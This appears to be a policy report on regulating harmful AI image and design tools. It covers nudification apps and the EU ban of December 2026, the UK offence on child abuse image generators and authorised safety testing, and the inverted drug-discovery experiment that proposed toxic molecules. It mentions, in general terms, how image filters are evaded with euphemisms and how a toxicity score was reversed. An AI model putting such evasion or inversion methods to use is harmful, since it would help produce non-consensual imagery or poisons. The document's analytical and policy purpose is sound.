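Only 3.6 percent of the requests involved a recognisable person, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other pictures showed real people. The contrast with Civitai is still large, since the most popular adapters there depicted actors, musicians and internet personalities. Removing those adapters therefore mainly helps famous women and does little to protect a student whose classmate has one photograph of her.

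## Nudification apps and the EU ban of December 2026

A nudification app turns a single photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The EU has banned these apps since 2 December 2026. Unlike the compute thresholds, the ban applies to AI systems of any size. Whether it covers a system depends on what the system is for and how well its provider has safeguarded it.

### DeepNude

DeepNude, which an anonymous developer released for home computers in 2019, was the first nudification app to become widely known. It used pix2pix, a published method for turning one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch of a handbag into a photograph of one.

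Pix2pix trains two networks together. The generator receives an input picture and produces an output. The discriminator sees the input next to either the generator's output or the real answer, and has to tell which it is looking at. Training adjusts the generator to reduce this error:

error = how easily the discriminator spots the fake + λ × average pixel difference from the real answer

The pixel difference keeps the output close to the target image, the discriminator pushes it to look like a real photograph, and λ sets the balance between the two. DeepNude's developer said the app used several networks in turn to find the clothes, mask them, estimate the anatomy underneath and draw it.

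DeepNude worked only on women, because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. The developer withdrew it within days of press coverage in June 2019, but buyers already had the program and other people reposted the code. By 2020, a Telegram bot apparently based on that code was producing fake nudes on request. The name still attracts customers, and in 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, searched for such apps in Apple's and Google's stores using the term "deepnude".

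### The size of the market

Newer services typically run on general image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites in March 2026 that turned uploaded pictures of real people into sexual images or videos. From December to March, these sites had an estimated 40.1 million unique visitors a month, including more than 9 million for the largest.

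The number of people who made fake nudes could be lower or higher than 40 million. The total adds up estimates for separate sites, so it probably counts a person who tried three sites as three people. The list also includes general face-swap and video tools that failed to block sexual use, and some of their visitors must have wanted something else. But the researchers had no traffic data for 21 sites, and their count leaves out Telegram bots and models that people run at home.

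The market has probably grown, although nobody has tracked the same set of sites over time. In 2023, the research firm Graphika found that 34 providers had 24 million monthly visitors. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Clothoff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

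Most sites offer a few free images and then charge between 10 cents and a dollar for each additional image. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, who earn up to 40 percent of the sales they generate. If that is true, affiliates alone generated at least $6.5 million in sales.

Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports on a George Mason University survey of 557 teenagers in the United States. More than half said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims.

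In September 2026, AI Forensics, the non-profit behind the study of Hugging Face's image editors, began tracking a network of more than 400 apps and websites that hid sexual deepfake tools while posing as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. At one point, its operators were registering about 30 new app websites a week, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools, Researchers Find*.

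### What the regulation prohibits

Before the ban, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes mostly through rules on privacy, transparency and the spread of illegal content. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a gap in the law. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch by Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), supported a ban, arguing that existing rules mainly addressed what happened to an image after someone made it.

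The issue became urgent in late December 2025, when users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress the women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, according to the Hungarian news site 444. The European Parliament added a ban to its position on the AI Act amendments in March 2026, and negotiators agreed on the final version in May.

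The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act:

- **Intimate material:** AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent.
- **Child sexual abuse material:** AI systems that generate or alter material that meets the EU's existing legal definition, including wholly synthetic material.

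The prohibition on child abuse material applies regardless of consent, and even if the child is not identifiable. It exempts people who have a defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies. A tester's legal position may therefore vary by country.

Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, break either prohibition if they supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. They also break it if they supply a system without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without "significant technical modification". The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse.

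The ban on use is narrower. It applies only to "deployers" who use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so accidental output doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of "deployer", which the amendments don't change, leaves out anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The ban therefore apparently doesn't cover a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate, though it does cover a business that sells fake nudes. The Brussels Times (2026) reported the Commission's announcement as saying that these systems cannot be used in the EU, which sounds broader than the law is.

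The pupil may still be committing a crime under national law. A 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation of the image. A woman who posts a holiday photograph, or who once sent somebody a real nude, has not consented to a fake nude. A provider whose system is meant for intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. AlgorithmWatch had asked for mandatory consent requests whenever an image depicts a real person.

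The ban covers only images in which the person looks realistic, whether or not the scene does. It would cover a convincing picture of a woman naked on the moon, but not a cartoon of her. The law also excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so an edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini seems to be legal under this rule, although users humiliated many women on X with requests of roughly that kind.

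### Applying the ban to three cases

A website that promises to undress any woman in a photograph is intended to make prohibited material, and the AI Act counts such advertising as evidence of intended purpose. The regulator doesn't have to measure the model's capabilities or show that its filters are inadequate. Terms of use that require customers to have permission wouldn't help the operator. Several Telegram bots have such a rule, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no sign that any of the bots it examined enforced it.

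Small companies could face fines far below €35 million. The maximum for large companies is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but under the AI Act's original text, small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two. A site with €2 million in annual revenue would face a fine of at most €140,000, though authorities could also order it off the market.

A general image generator with weak filters is a harder case. Suppose its provider markets it for fashion and portraits, but it undresses people whenever users replace "nude" with a euphemism. That output is reproducible and doesn't require technical changes, so whether the ban applies depends on the safeguards. Many existing products would have trouble showing that theirs are adequate. Researchers tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could make fake nudes and another 16 refused only some of the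 attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores*.

The ban does not make clear how effective a filter has to be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that missed one request in a thousand would still let through 3,000 images from three million requests. A provider could probably defend such a filter if it fixed known weaknesses promptly, but would have a much weaker case if it left a published workaround in place for months.

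The last example is an anonymous user who uploads a free adapter for making nudes of a particular actress. Even if the filename makes the purpose obvious, the ban probably doesn't apply, because it covers AI systems and an adapter is only an add-on to a model. "Placing on the market" also requires a commercial activity, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. A free product can still be commercial, but a hobbyist who earns nothing from an upload is unlikely to meet that definition. The ban would much more easily cover someone who charges for access to the adapter and a base model through a website.

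The base model's developer might be responsible instead, depending on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If loading an adapter or switching off a filter counts, the developer of an open-weight model faces little legal risk. If it doesn't, filters offer the developer little protection because anyone can remove them, and the developer would have to rely mainly on keeping sexual images out of the training data. The recital mentions open-source releases only when discussing corrections after reported misuse, and says that what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system.

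The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines won't settle how the bans apply to adapters, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

### App stores, search engines and advertisements

The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to send its questions to Google, Apple and Meta on the day the ban took effect. It asked whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

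App stores have made money from these products. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 64 apps that could digitally undress women, with 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store and 38 on both. The apps had earned $117 million in total, and the stores could have taken up to 30 percent of that, or about $35 million. Some were general photo and video apps, so only part of this money came from undressing people.

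The stores have since removed the most obvious products. By June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's searches for terms such as "nudify" no longer returned any. For an investigation published in October, the Tech Transparency Project searched for face-swap, image-editing and video apps and found 135 that it considered capable of nudification. It used test accounts for fictional 13-year-old boys, according to International Business Times' *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026). Apple objected that some were ordinary editing apps that couldn't make nudes. The project had counted pictures of people in bikinis and lingerie as nudification, so some of the 135 apps would fall outside the EU ban.

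The disguised apps that AI Forensics found were harder to detect because they changed what they displayed according to the user's location, language and device. Installing the app through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement for its deepfake features seems to have been one trigger. An Apple reviewer who opened the app directly would see a tool for dressing up pets, while a customer who came from the advertisement would see templates for sexual and violent images. Apple said the apps had changed after passing review, and it removed 19 of them.

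Checking advertisements would catch such apps more effectively, because an advertisement has to reveal what the product does if it is to attract customers. Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to this network, but its checks have often missed operators it already knew about. Indicator found at least 11,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2026. Of these, 5,909 promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had previously reported to Meta, so a simple blocklist could have stopped more than half.

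EU rules also require platforms to reveal who pays for each advertisement. In *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown*, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, reported that Meta had accepted names such as "AB" and "111" from these advertisers in Europe. Meta's listings for the same apps in Singapore and Taiwan gave accurate business names, so the company evidently had them.

About a quarter of visits to the ten busiest nudification sites came from unpaid search results. Links to such tools appeared on the first page of Google, Bing and Yahoo results, some of them in lists of "best" apps, including one on a website about crochet. When researchers asked six chatbots for the same information, all six refused.

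Slightly more than half of visits to those ten sites came from people who went there directly. Removing the sites from search results would probably do more to stop new customers than existing ones. Similarly, removing an app from a store doesn't necessarily disable copies already on people's phones. By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project identified and Google had removed six, but all of them still worked on the project's test phones.

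Payment firms might have less influence over nudification sites than they had over Civitai. Many sites display card logos, but researchers who followed the payments on 28 of them found that some card options went through cryptocurrency companies. Some sites accept Telegram Stars, a currency people can buy through Apple and Google. One site paid individuals to accept customers' money through personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and pass it on.

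Hosting is more concentrated. Cloudflare, which delivers websites and protects them from attack, served 58 percent of the 181 sites, and Vercel served 16 percent. There is no suggestion that either company knew what these customers were doing. By dropping these sites, the two companies could disrupt most of the market, but operators can quickly move to another provider, so a single round of removals wouldn't achieve much.

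### Objections to the ban

Some critics doubt that anyone will enforce the ban. Many national authorities may lack the legal powers to do so, according to Tech Policy Press, as cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. This is a serious problem for enforcement against small nudification sites, most of which are likely to fall under national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of the largest platforms and search engines. It could therefore act on Grok but probably not on an independent site that uses Stable Diffusion.

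People and organisations can also complain to the authorities or ask a court to apply the ban, so a slow regulator need not block every case. They would still need to identify the operator and pay for a lawyer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an undated analysis of the Act's older prohibitions, noted that no enforcement actions had yet emerged. The nudification ban is only days old, so it is too early to tell from the lack of fines whether it will work.

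Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that the law protects only identifiable people, so victims must show that others can recognise them by a name, face or other characteristic. This could exclude a woman whose face is cropped out, even though she and her former partner know who she is. Silvia Semenzin, co-author of the AI Forensics report on Hugging Face, argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove they never gave it.

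These objections are stronger for individual complaints than for action against a whole service. A regulator could show what a nudification site does by uploading a photograph of a consenting tester, without involving a victim. The recital also puts the burden of collecting and demonstrating consent on providers whose systems are meant for intimate images. It gives no equally clear rule for someone who finds a single fake of herself made with a general image generator.

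Operators outside the EU are the hardest to regulate. The AI Act applies to any provider that supplies the European market, wherever it is based, but regulators can't easily collect fines from companies they can't find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One busy service was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of use specified Estonian law.

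The ban still gives app stores and hosting firms a clear reason to drop nudification apps, since they no longer have to decide whether the product itself is legal. Dropping the apps won't affect people who follow guides on 4chan and run open-weight models on their own computers, and their personal use appears to be outside the ban.

### American and British law

The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. CBS News pointed out that the Act doesn't target the tools that make deepfakes. A victim can therefore get a fake taken down while the service that produced it stays online.

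American cities and companies have sued over nudification tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued Clothoff and other services in August 2024. A former employee told Der Spiegel that Clothoff's operators seemed unimpressed and had bought a network of competing apps, according to *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*. The city has since moved to make Apple and Google remove dozens of apps from their stores.

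In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI, over more than 87,000 advertisements on at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked more companies and at least 23 web domains to the app. A representative of the app said it had permanently shut down. The shutdown may be a success for the lawsuit, but Meta was still running thousands of advertisements for similar tools the following year.

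Britain has gone further than the EU or the US federal government in making individuals criminally liable. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The pupil whom the EU ban leaves to national law could therefore commit an offence in England or Wales if the classmate was an adult. Images of children fall under separate, stricter laws.

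Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools. Offences in British Acts often take effect later than the Act itself, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue wrote in July that it was too early to judge this one. App stores remain a gap, because the Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines, but not app stores, to assess the risk of illegal content.

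## The UK offence on child sexual abuse image generators

British law also targets models used to make child sexual abuse images, and it applies to individuals as well as companies. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a model built to create such images, whether or not anyone has used it. The Act became law in April 2026, but this offence had not taken effect by late August. The Act also lets ministers authorise safety tests, because testers usually have to create an abuse image to confirm that a model can produce one.

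### The gap in the old law

The laws that make AI-generated abuse images illegal in Britain long predate AI image generators. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Parliament extended the law on indecent photographs of children in 1994 to cover "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. A 2009 law covers certain non-photographic images, such as cartoons. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in the article, says there is some uncertainty about which law applies to images that are very realistic but still recognisably artificial.

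Neither law covered the models, because a model file contains weights and no pictures. Police who found an adapter trained on abuse images, but none of the images themselves, couldn't charge its owner with possessing it. In November 2025, Home Office minister Lord Hanson confirmed in the House of Lords that models fine-tuned to generate abuse images were still legal (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says offenders were also selling these models to each other for significant profits.

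### The Internet Watch Foundation's evidence

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, discovered an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Offenders could use these models to make new images of the victims, so removing the existing photographs of their abuse is no longer enough. The page is better evidence for a law on models than any count of images, because it shows offenders sharing the tools.

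The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos account for the whole increase, rising from 13 to more than 3,400. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that 65 percent of these videos were in Category A, the most severe. Subtracting the videos from the totals suggests that still images fell from about 7,000 to just over 4,500.

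The IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). If the second half is similar, the 2026 total will also be far above the 2024 total. In the same six months, children made 420 reports of suspected fakes of themselves to a helpline run by the IWF and Childline, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

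These figures count what analysts found and what children reported, so they depend partly on where analysts looked. One large collection could change a year's total. The figures also don't separate images made with purpose-built models from those made with nudification apps or general image generators. We therefore can't use them to tell how many images section 72 might prevent.

### What section 72 prohibits

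The offence covers any "thing" that someone has "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so an adapter should count even without its base model. The EU's parallel ban is weaker here because it covers AI systems and probably misses an adapter that a hobbyist shares for free. The UK offence also has no exception for personal use and no minimum model size.

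The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months must also follow the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it is guilty too. British nationals and companies can face prosecution for committing the offence abroad.

Northern Ireland has a nearly identical offence in section 73, and Scotland has one in section 74. The Scottish version covers only generators of photographs and pseudo-photographs, so it appears to leave out a model made to generate cartoons.

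The accused has a defence if they can prove one of the following:

- Someone sent them the generator unasked, and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- They didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This applies to possessing or supplying a generator, but not to making one.
- They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
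- They were working for the intelligence services, or for the communications regulator Ofcom on online safety.

Companies that only carry internet traffic or store temporary copies of files have their own exemptions. A company that hosts users' files, as model repositories do, is exempt if it didn't know that an upload was a generator and promptly removed it or blocked access once it found out. A host would otherwise risk prosecution for every file it hadn't inspected.

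The exemption gives hosts a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to look for these models themselves, because a host only has to act on models it knows about. Once a host has identified one generator, hash matching could find exact copies on other sites.

### Whether the offence is in force

Section 72 takes effect only on a date that ministers set by regulations under section 255 of the Act. Authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set the dates for their own versions. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the first regulations brought only some of the Act into force, on 29 June, and that more would follow. In late August, the official online text still labelled all three generator offences "prospective", meaning they had no start date.

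Ministers have brought more of the Act into force since then. The law firm PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives 6 November as the start date for new offences on violent and incest-themed pornography, but that doesn't show that section 72 also started. In October, Free Press Journal described adapting a model for this purpose as already illegal. This may mean only that Parliament had passed the law, since the government spokesperson quoted in the article spoke of "banning" such models as still under way. The offence may therefore have started this autumn, but its status in early December is uncertain.

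### How a safety test can break the law

Developers normally test a guardrail by trying to get past it. For most harmful requests this is legal, and a tester who gets instructions for making a weapon can report the failure to the engineers. But if a guardrail against child sexual abuse imagery fails, the tester is left with an illegal image and can commit further offences by keeping it or sending it to a colleague.

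| What a tester might do | Possible offence without authorisation |
|---|---|
| Download a suspected generator | Possessing a generator, once section 72 is in force |
| Fine-tune a model to see how easily offenders could adapt it | Making or adapting a generator, once section 72 is in force |
| Get an abuse image out of a model | Making an indecent image of a child |
| Keep the image as evidence | Possessing an indecent image |
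| Send the image to the developer | Distributing an indecent image |

The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse images. As a result, they can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

Preventing crime is one of the defences to the generator offence, and a company might argue that it tests models for that purpose. The older law against making indecent images of children has a similar defence, but the accused has to prove that making the image was necessary to prevent crime. A court might not accept that a routine product test was necessary, and few companies would ask their staff to take that risk.

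Section 72 could make some research harder. A researcher can currently inspect a suspicious adapter's weights without generating anything, but once the offence takes effect, just having the adapter could be a crime.

### The technology testing defence

Sections 111 and 112 let ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test technology. An authorised tester could investigate whether someone had built or adapted a model to make illegal material, or test whether a general model could make it. The defence could cover all the offences in the table, as well as offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, so it could also help people test the nudification tools described in the previous section.

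The government originally planned to cover only investigations of child abuse image generators. Ministers replaced that plan with the wider power in November 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as possible testers. Ministers could also authorise government staff.

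They could attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees to cover the scheme's running costs, and withdraw permission. The regulations could also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for an expert group to design safeguards that stop images from leaking and support researchers who find the work distressing.

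The two sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they can't protect anyone until ministers write regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers don't seem to have made any regulations so far. Once regulations are in place, ministers can authorise each tester without another vote. The Home Office argues that this will let it add testers quickly as the technology changes. Ministers will also decide whether a university lab or a small open-source developer gets the same chance as a large company, and the fees could matter more to the smaller applicants.

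### Assessing a model without making images

Testers can avoid the worst legal problems by looking for signs that a model could produce abuse images, for example in its training data, instead of asking it to produce them. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web images that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel used several methods, including comparing hashes with those of known abuse images, and found more than 3,200 suspected cases. Outside specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them.

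This approach works well for finding known images in a published dataset, and the developer can then remove them. It is much less reliable as a test of the finished model. The confirmed images made up fewer than one in five million entries in LAION-5B, and their presence doesn't show what a model learned from them. A model trained on a clean dataset may still be unsafe, because it may combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. Offenders also don't publish their training data, although police may find it on a seized computer.

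Another approach is to test separately whether a model can draw ordinary, clothed children and whether it can draw lawful nude pictures of adults, without ever asking for the two together. A model that can't do one of these is probably less dangerous. But many general models can do both, so the test would flag many products that nobody built for abuse. It could also clear a base model that becomes dangerous when someone loads an adapter that supplies the missing ability.

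Weight analysis might suit purpose-built adapters better. A detector like the one in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* could screen uploads without generating images, though that work used only harmless stand-ins.

None of these methods has been validated to the standard a regulator would want. To validate an indirect test, researchers need to know how often it wrongly clears or wrongly flags a model. That normally means checking directly whether at least some of the models can produce abuse images, which is illegal. Weight detectors are an exception, because researchers could try them on adapters that police had seized and already identified from the training data. The researchers would generate no images but would still need permission to hold the adapters. Such a trial would be a good early use of the testing defence.

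### Testing under American law

Testers in the United States face a similar problem. Federal law prohibits making or possessing sexually explicit images of minors, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor. It has had no equivalent of the British scheme for authorising testers. A defence protects someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities, but it doesn't cover making them.

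American law is more permissive about some wholly synthetic images. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography because it covered images that involved no real child and were not legally obscene. Congress passed a narrower law the following year. The ruling gives some defendants a constitutional argument, but a company could hardly base a testing programme on it, because the tester can't know in advance whether an output will resemble a real child or whether a jury would find it obscene.

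British authorisation wouldn't remove the legal risk for companies that work in both the UK and the US. A developer with permission to run a test in London could still risk prosecution if its engineers in California ran the same test or received the images.

### Proving what a model is for

The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to make abuse material. The Act contains no general exemption for developers, so their protection comes from the words "made or adapted for use". A company that releases a general image model has made it for drawing almost anything, and on an ordinary reading, the possibility of misuse doesn't turn it into a child abuse image generator. The government's assurance therefore looks sound for most companies, though the courts will ultimately decide what the words mean.

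The same words make some offenders hard to convict. Cases will be easiest to prove when prosecutors find a model alongside the abuse images used to train it, or when the seller advertised its purpose. The page with models of 128 victims would be strong evidence of that kind. A case involving an adapter trained on ordinary photographs of one child will be much harder to prove. The factsheet gives the likeness of a specific child as an example of what offenders train on, but a parent could make a similar file for birthday cards. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as messages, search history or images the owner had already made with the adapter. If they have such images, they can already charge the owner under older laws.

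Models for adult pornography are another difficult case. Suppose a developer removes a model's filters and fine-tunes it on lawful pornography, and offenders then find that it also produces abuse images. The developer did not adapt the model for that purpose. Continuing to distribute it after learning of the problem would be reckless, but prosecutors would still have to show that someone had made or adapted it to create abuse images. The defence of not knowing becomes relevant only after they have proved this.

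The offence is therefore more likely to leave careless developers unpunished than to punish innocent ones. The EU ban addresses carelessness more directly because it also applies to providers whose systems lack reasonable safeguards.

### Calls for a duty to test

Campaigners want British law to require those safeguards as well. The testing defence would allow companies to look for this problem but would not require them to. *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, from the news aggregator in Briefly, quotes a response to the announcement that called for a "mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". The IWF wants companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release, and its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, has backed binding legislation. In polling the charity published in March, 82 percent of British adults said the government should make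 sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that "nothing is off the table" but has not committed to a law.

A duty to test would do most good if it applied to the companies that publish base models, because they can change a model before millions of people have a copy. For an open-weight model, the tests would have to include what happens after somebody removes the filters or fine-tunes it, since testers would learn little about how offenders use the model if they only tested it with its guardrails on. Authorised testers would also need strict limits, because training a model on real abuse images, even to see how easily it can be done, would use the victims' pictures again.

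Even a well-designed duty would come too late for the base models that offenders already have. It also wouldn't bind the people who adapt those models, who don't intend to apply for a permit. The police would depend on section 72 to deal with those people and the models on their computers.

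## Biological and chemical design models

Prosecutors using the UK offence will have to show what a model was made for. Purpose is a much less useful test for AI models that design proteins, genomes or drug-like molecules, because scientists build nearly all of them for medicine or basic research, yet some could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon. Many of these design models are free to download, and compute thresholds rarely cover them because most are small.

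### The toxic-molecule experiment

The best-known demonstration is Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' 2022 experiment with drug-discovery software. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the company had to prepare a conference presentation on how people could misuse this technology, so its scientists tried misusing their own software.

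Programs of this kind typically work in a loop. One model proposes molecules, other models predict their properties, and the program turns the predictions into a score that guides the next proposals. For the experiment, the scientists made predicted toxicity raise the score instead of lowering it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that the program produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

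The experiment showed that the reversal took little work. A program that keeps toxic molecules out of medicines has to predict toxicity well, and the same predictions can guide a search for poisons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the candidates included known toxic agents as well as new ones. The presence of known agents suggests the program was searching among roughly the right kinds of molecules.

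But nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so all 40,000 were predictions. Someone who wanted to use one would still have to work out how to make it, get the ingredients and avoid being poisoned. The experiment also doesn't show what a beginner could do, since professionals ran it using software they already knew.

In a reply a few weeks later, *A different shade of grey* (2022), Chris von Csefalvay called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already had enough such agents. This is a good objection to the most alarming headlines. A new poison would matter mainly if it were easier to make or harder to detect than existing ones, and the experiment didn't test either. The objection is weaker against the general point about reversibility, which also applies to biology, where a new design could matter more.

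### Why these tools are a borderline case

The drug company's software clearly wasn't a purpose-built harmful model before the experiment, but changing only its scoring arguably made it one for six hours.

Biological design models can have both beneficial and harmful uses, whereas an adapter for making nudes of an actress has hardly any other use. A vaccine designer needs predictions of how a virus might mutate to escape people's immunity, but someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might need them too. Even a tool built to design toxins can have an innocent purpose, because some medicines come from venoms. Chan and colleagues point out that safety tools for recognising dangerous biological designs could also be reversed to search for such designs.

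The harm therefore depends on what a user does with the tool, and the builder's purpose is almost no help in predicting it. A law modelled on the UK offence, which covers things "made or adapted for" abuse, would cover almost no biological tools. The second part of the EU's nudification ban is a closer fit, because it depends on whether a provider took reasonable precautions against foreseeable results. But someone would have to decide which results count, and Chan and colleagues say developers and policymakers lack clear, consistently applied boundaries for this.

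Regulators can assess a typical protein or genome model's capability and who has access to it, but not its disposition to refuse harmful requests. Unlike a chatbot, which receives requests in words and can refuse them, the model receives a sequence of letters and returns another sequence or a number. Nothing in the input explains why the user wants the output.

### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to assess both in their Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025. It is one of the few attempts to compare narrow models across a whole field. The method, as Zakaria (2026) of RAND Europe sets it out in a presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, has six steps:

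1. **Define the categories.** There were eight, including protein engineering, small-molecule design, vaccine design, predicting the properties of pathogens, and planning or automating experiments.
2. **Search for tools.** A literature search found 890, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45.
3. **Make a shortlist.** The researchers identified 367 tools that might be at the frontier of their field, then chose 57 that covered a variety of tasks, designs and potential misuses.
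4. **Describe the landscape.** They recorded when and where developers had released the tools, and which stages of making a weapon each might help with.
5. **Assess each tool.** One assessment covered its misuse-relevant capabilities, and another covered its maturity and availability.
6. **Combine the assessments** into a composite score, which determines how urgently somebody should act.

The search results in the presentation add up to 1,131 tools, while the published Index has 1,107. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

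A documented program that anyone can download is a more urgent problem than a prototype that works only in its inventor's laboratory, even if both predict dangerous mutations equally well. A test of capability alone would rate the two tools the same, but the composite score can reflect the difference because it also includes maturity and availability.

The Index used a traffic-light system for the results:

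| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Remaining tools | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so their developers can't recall them. Of all 57 tools, 47 had at least one open component.

The 61.5 percent figure isn't good evidence of how often scientists give away dangerous tools. It is based on only 13 tools, so reclassifying one would move it by almost 8 percentage points. Availability also counts towards a tool's rating, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable but less accessible one. The Index also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. This is more informative, because if developers had been holding back their riskiest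 work, the more dangerous tools should have been harder to get.

The 23 percent figure applies only to the 57 tools that the researchers picked from the most advanced of the 1,107. Most of the others are presumably less worrying.

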